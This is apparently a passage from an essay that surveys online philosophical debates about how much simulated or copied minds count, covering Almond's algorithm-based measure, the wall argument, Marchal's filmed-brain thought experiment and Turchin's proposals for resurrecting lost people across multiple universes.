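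The story is psychologically believable, but it follows only the survivors, whose attitudes would look the same whether or not they were right to ignore the others. O'Brien says that immortalism wins there "not by having a better argument". Mallah agrees that reason alone doesn't determine what to care about, but reports that in many discussions with defenders of quantum suicide, they turned out to want more measure and hadn't realised that they would lose it. That is Mallah's own reading, but it is based on conversations with real people rather than on fictional characters.

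## Which minds count for more if everything exists?

Quantum mechanics gives each branch a measure, but it doesn't determine how to weigh two minds in the same branch, such as two computer simulations of one person. Almond tried to extend measure to cases like this, starting from a puzzle about what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

The molecules in a wall pass through an enormous number of states. With enough freedom to choose what each state stands for, someone could draw up a table that matches the wall's states, step by step, to those of any program. The philosopher John Searle used the word processor WordStar as his example in 1990. Hilary Putnam had published a more rigorous version of the argument in 1988, as a reader pointed out in steven0461's LessWrong thread. Many people think a mind exists wherever the right program runs. If they are right, and matching states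 this way counts as running a program, the wall contains every possible mind. Searle called this problem "universal realizability" and held that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, and that the physical substrate matters.

### Almond's answer

Almond accepted that the minds in the wall exist, but argued that they have very little measure. This is the central idea of his series *Minds, Substrate, Measure and Value*, which he summarised several times on LessWrong. Picking out a mind from physical events takes an algorithm, and a mind's measure is the share of all possible finding algorithms that would find it. A fairly short algorithm can find a mind running on an ordinary computer, but one that finds the same mind in a wall has to contain the table. Almond therefore wrote in 2010 that how much a copy of a mind counts depends on its substrate.

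This illustration uses invented numbers and one simple way of counting. If each algorithm is a string of bits chosen by coin tosses, a particular 100-bit algorithm has a 2^-100 chance of coming up, and a 110-bit one has a 2^-110 chance. If the shortest algorithm that finds a mind in a computer has 100 bits, and the shortest that finds it in a rock has 110, the rock's copy has about 1/1,024 of the measure of the computer's copy. In general, k extra bits reduce the measure by a factor of about 2^k. A real rock would need far more than ten extra bits. In the discussion, Almond imagined a mind that took 10^21 bits to write down. If the table had to supply most of those bits, even 2^166 such rocks, roughly one for every atom in the Earth, would add no noticeable measure.

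The value of k depends on the language of the algorithms. If a language had a one-digit command for reading minds out of rocks, rocks would be full of high-measure minds. Almond wanted to compare languages directly, without reference to hardware or physics, to find the one with the fewest built-in biases. An anonymous reader replied that this would only replace one bias with another. The same problem came up on the everything-list after Tenneson (2008), in *Discussion of the MUH*, invited comments on Tegmark's idea that the universe is a mathematical structure. A newcomer, nichomachus, asked whether measuring a universe's complexity by its shortest program assumes a particular kind of computer. The choice of language matters little for rocks, because translating between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but it could determine which of two similar computers counts for more.

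### Does the interpreter do all the work?

The LessWrong commenter SilasBarta objected that the interpretation of the wall does the computing and the molecules are just background noise. A computer's screen and keyboard follow the same rules however long the program runs, but the wall's table has to keep growing. Almond answered that we might care only about a computation lasting ten seconds, for which a fixed table is enough. His measure can also account for the table's growth. If the table needs 100 more bits for every second, the measure of a mind in the wall is multiplied by 2^-1,000 for ten seconds and by 2^-2,000 for twenty, while the measure of the same mind on a computer isn't reduced this way.

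SilasBarta then proposed a test: an object runs a program only to the extent that looking at the object tells you something about the program's results. An interpreter longer than the program it finds would fail. Almond had accepted this idea in the 1990s but later gave it up. He imagined a mind in a virtual world that gradually encrypts itself, becoming slightly harder to find with each step. He asked whether a mind of 10^21 bits would be conscious as long as a program of that length could find it, then vanish when the search took one bit more. SilasBarta compared such a mind to a computer whose every answer the buyer has to check by hand. Almond replied that he would want his money back long before that cutoff, and that nothing special happened at it.

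A program of about 10^21 bits could write out the whole mind without any input, so an interpreter longer than that gains nothing from the wall. SilasBarta was right that the wall isn't doing the computing. But this doesn't show that the encrypted mind's experience stops at that length, which was Almond's point.

Another commenter, loqi, asked who was supposed to be doing the finding, and whether an encrypted mind that gives its key to a few friends would exist more for them. By Almond's definition it wouldn't, because the share is counted over all possible algorithms, whether or not anyone has them. Having low measure wouldn't feel any different either. Measure affects only what you should expect when you don't know which copy you are. If one copy has a thousandth of the other's measure, your chance of being that copy is 1 in 1,001.

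### A billion red balls

Suppose you know you are a simulated person about to open a box. The ball inside is red in a billion identical simulations and blue in one other. Almond thought you should expect red. A common reply is that identical copies count only once, so the chances are even. Almond objected that no two copies are exactly identical. One computer might store a digit as 11.964 volts and another as 11.985. We usually ignore the difference, but another interpretation could treat them as different programs. It is also unclear where a program ends and the room around the computer begins. If such details can turn one copy into a billion, the rule that identical copies count only once doesn't settle the odds.

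Loqi was not troubled by this sensitivity and expected to experience both colours. Almond replied that the copying was already over and the only question was which simulation you were in. Loqi still refused to identify with just one simulation before the box was opened, because the experiences were the same until then.

Counting minds by the number of machines also causes trouble. Suppose an engineer joins the billion red-ball computers, part by part, into one giant computer in which every component has a billion duplicates. If only separate machines count, the chance of blue rises from about one in a billion to one half, although nothing has changed inside any simulation. Almond avoided this by counting redundant parts like extra copies, since both give more ways to find the mind. In the coin-tossing illustration, a billion places to look are worth about 30 bits, because 2^30 is just over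 a billion.

This also affects what we should value. Almond suggested that a person running on a billion identical machines might have reason to care if 90 per cent of them were about to be switched off, much as in quantum suicide. Loqi thought the only difference would be that the person could find fewer copies of themselves in their surroundings. Almond's measure implies that something has diminished, but not that this is bad for the person.

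### From minds to everything

Almond thought the argument had to cover all objects, because otherwise minds would have a special status. If every interpretation of an object picks out something real, then so does an algorithm that reads very little data, or none. Some reality would therefore exist even if there were only logic to start with. Almond said this made a physical reality "mandatory".

Loqi had asked about the dust hypothesis from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, that scattered pieces of the universe, put together in different ways, make up other universes. Almond saw a resemblance to his own view, but pointed out that his doesn't need a universe to rearrange, as Egan's does. He added that Egan's characters would lose a huge amount of measure without feeling any different.

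In 2010 Almond announced that he would answer LessWrong's objections in Part 4 of the series and that he hoped to extend the argument to cosmology in Part 5. The seventh and last part listed in the Reducing Suffering catalogue is titled *Convergence on the Mathematical Universe*. The 2009 comments already come close to Tegmark's view, because an algorithm applied to nothing is a purely mathematical object.

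Loqi asked whether every definition of physical existence would make a physical reality mandatory in the same way. This is a serious objection, because defining every interpretation as real doesn't establish that there are any interpretations. Someone who doubts the everything hypothesis may deny that unused algorithms exist in the relevant sense. The ontological argument for God also moves from a definition to existence, and Almond wrote a refutation of a modern version of it.

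### Computation or information?

A month before the LessWrong thread, Kelly (2009), in *Consciousness is information?*, proposed to the everything-list that consciousness belongs to information, not to the process that produces the information. Papaioannou replied that any physical system would then be conscious, since one could map it onto any information, but added that this was a drawback only for people who took it on faith that the conclusion was false. Kelly accepted the conclusion and, because the right key can extract any message from any text, thought it best to say that information needs no substrate to exist. Since most possible patterns are random, most conscious observers would then see chaos. "So be it," Kelly wrote, and suggested that the worlds in our dreams are as real as the waking one.

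Almond's view allows as many minds, but weights them, which affects whether we should expect our orderly experience to continue. Suppose an orderly stream of 1,000 bits of experience follows from a 100-bit rule, while a chaotic one needs a 20-bit copying instruction plus the 1,000 bits. The orderly stream has a weight of 2^-100 and each chaotic one has 2^-1,020. There are about 2^1,000 chaotic streams, so together they weigh 2^-20 and still outweigh the orderly one. But if your first 500 bits have followed the rule, only about 2^500 chaotic streams match your past. Their combined weight is 2^-520, far below the orderly stream's 2^-100, so you should be extremely confident that the order will continue. The weighting therefore gives people in an orderly world a reason to expect it to stay orderly, though it doesn't explain why they started out in one. Kelly, who wrote of just happening to inhabit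 such a world, has no comparable reason.

The list called this the white rabbit problem, after the absurd events that a theory containing everything seems to predict. Marchal approached it from the assumption that a digital brain could replace yours without your noticing. A single program could run every possible program by doing a little of each in turn. Your present state would occur in infinitely many of those computations, and Marchal argued that what you see next depends on all of them. On this view, the physical world is how the whole collection of computations looks from inside, whereas Tegmark thought it was one mathematical structure among others. Marchal wrote in Tenneson's thread that if the mathematics, once worked out, still predicted the white rabbits, the assumption about digital brains would be false.

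Marchal dismissed the wall argument. He told Kelly's thread that either there is a computation or there isn't, and that Putnam and others had confused a computation with a description of one. Even if the strange mappings counted, they would only add computations that arithmetic already contains. This makes the wall unimportant, but it doesn't determine how much each computation weighs. Marchal regarded the measure as well defined but still had to derive it, and he called the appearance of quantum interference an open problem. Almond offered a rule for the weights, but it depends on the choice of language.

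Marchal also argued against the idea that physical activity produces a mind by carrying out the right computation. In *MGA 2*, Marchal (2008) imagined Alice, whose artificial brain is a flat sheet of optical logic gates. A camera films the gates while Alice dreams of talking to a caterpillar. Later the gates break, and someone projects the film onto them so that its light replaces their missing signals. If Alice stays conscious as more and more gates fail, then eventually a mere film is conscious. Meeker was prepared to accept that, because the pattern on the film came from Alice's life.

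Kory Heath offered a version that resembles Almond's encrypted mind. Conscious creatures live in a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. On a second run, the computer applies the rule to half the cells and copies the rest from a record of the first run. Heath asked whether a creature with half its brain in each group would be conscious. Jason Resch thought a recording is not conscious, because one can interpret static information in endless ways. Papaioannou saw no contradiction in saying that a recording is conscious.

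Almond's measure avoids a sudden cut-off here as well, but doesn't settle whether the film is conscious. If finding a mind means recovering the sequence of its states, the film is about as easy to read as the working brain and should have similar measure. If it means finding something that would have responded differently to different inputs, the film doesn't contain a mind. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives weight to whether a system would have responded differently, and to how simple and reliable the interpretation is. Mallah (2014) instead looks for criteria that do not depend on an observer, just as a ball is both round and rubber whichever property an observer mentions.

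Papaioannou had a good thought experiment against tying consciousness too closely to causes. An operator carries a punched card from one half of a machine to the other, but mixes it up with other cards and loads the right one by luck. The second half then does exactly what it would have done without the mix-up. It would be strange if the machine's consciousness depended on whether the operator knew which card it was.

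### Bringing back a lost person

In Almond's essay *Many-Worlds Assisted Mind Uploading*, a technician refills a lost brain-scan file with random quantum digits. Turchin objects in *You Only Live Twice* that the restored person would have almost no measure. Each extra digit halves the share of branches with the right file. Turchin assumes that a mind takes up about 10^15 bytes, which makes the share at most 2^-(10^15).

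Almond's later cosmology makes the device look almost pointless. If algorithms that read no data can produce minds, an algorithm about as long as the lost file already gives the person roughly as much measure as the technician's lucky branch has. Specifying that branch takes as many bits as the algorithm, and finding the person there takes additional bits to locate and read the computer. Almond may never have connected the two ideas, but on the coin-tossing count the device adds less measure than the person already had.

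Damaged copies of minds are another problem. A file of 1,000 binary digits has 1,000 versions with one mistake and 499,500 with two, so damaged versions far outnumber the correct one. Turchin worries that many damaged minds would suffer.

He suggests several amendments, using the simplified case of Bob, who wants to bring back a friend, John Smith, and cares only about getting the name right. Random characters produce the name in fewer than one in 10^30 cases. Starting from a general model of a human being, with ordinary human names, raises this to one in 10^10. Bob's memories raise it further. If he is sure the surname was either Smith or Simpson, a quantum coin gives each a measure of one half. *Indirect Mind Uploading* (Almond, 2006) had proposed a method for gathering such information, which was to build a model of a person from records of their life, without a brain scan. Recordings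 of conversations would help, because each piece of data rules out many possible models. A yes-or-no fact that excludes half of the equally likely possibilities doubles the measure of the right one.

Turchin's most ambitious amendment relies on other universes. Suppose that in a second universe Bob's friend really was John Simpson, and that the Bob there tosses the same coin. Each toss produces half a measure of Smith and half of Simpson. Across both universes, each man comes back with a total measure of one, the same as before he died.

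A commenter on *Resurrection of the dead via multiverse-wide acausal cooperation*, where Turchin's scheme first appeared, objected that personalities come from real lives, not from independent random numbers, so most minds generated that way would have memories and skills that no life could have produced. Turchin's answer is to randomize a simulated life history and let the person develop from it.

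This makes the people more believable, but the totals are still correct only if the random choices match how common each life was. Suppose the friend was Smith in nine universes out of ten and Simpson in the tenth. Ten fair coins would bring back five measures of each, so Smith would lose four ninths of his measure and Simpson's would grow fivefold. A coin weighted nine to one would fix this, but Bob would have to know the proportions across universes he cannot observe. Bob could also create nobody and leave the work to his counterparts. Turchin accepts that some would do this and suggests that those with more resources could make up the difference.

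Turchin calls measure "poorly defined" and suggests that it may be proportional to the energy used to run a mind. Under that rule, an inefficient computer would give a simulated person more measure than an efficient one running the same program. Under Almond's rule, the extra energy would matter only if it made the mind easier to find.
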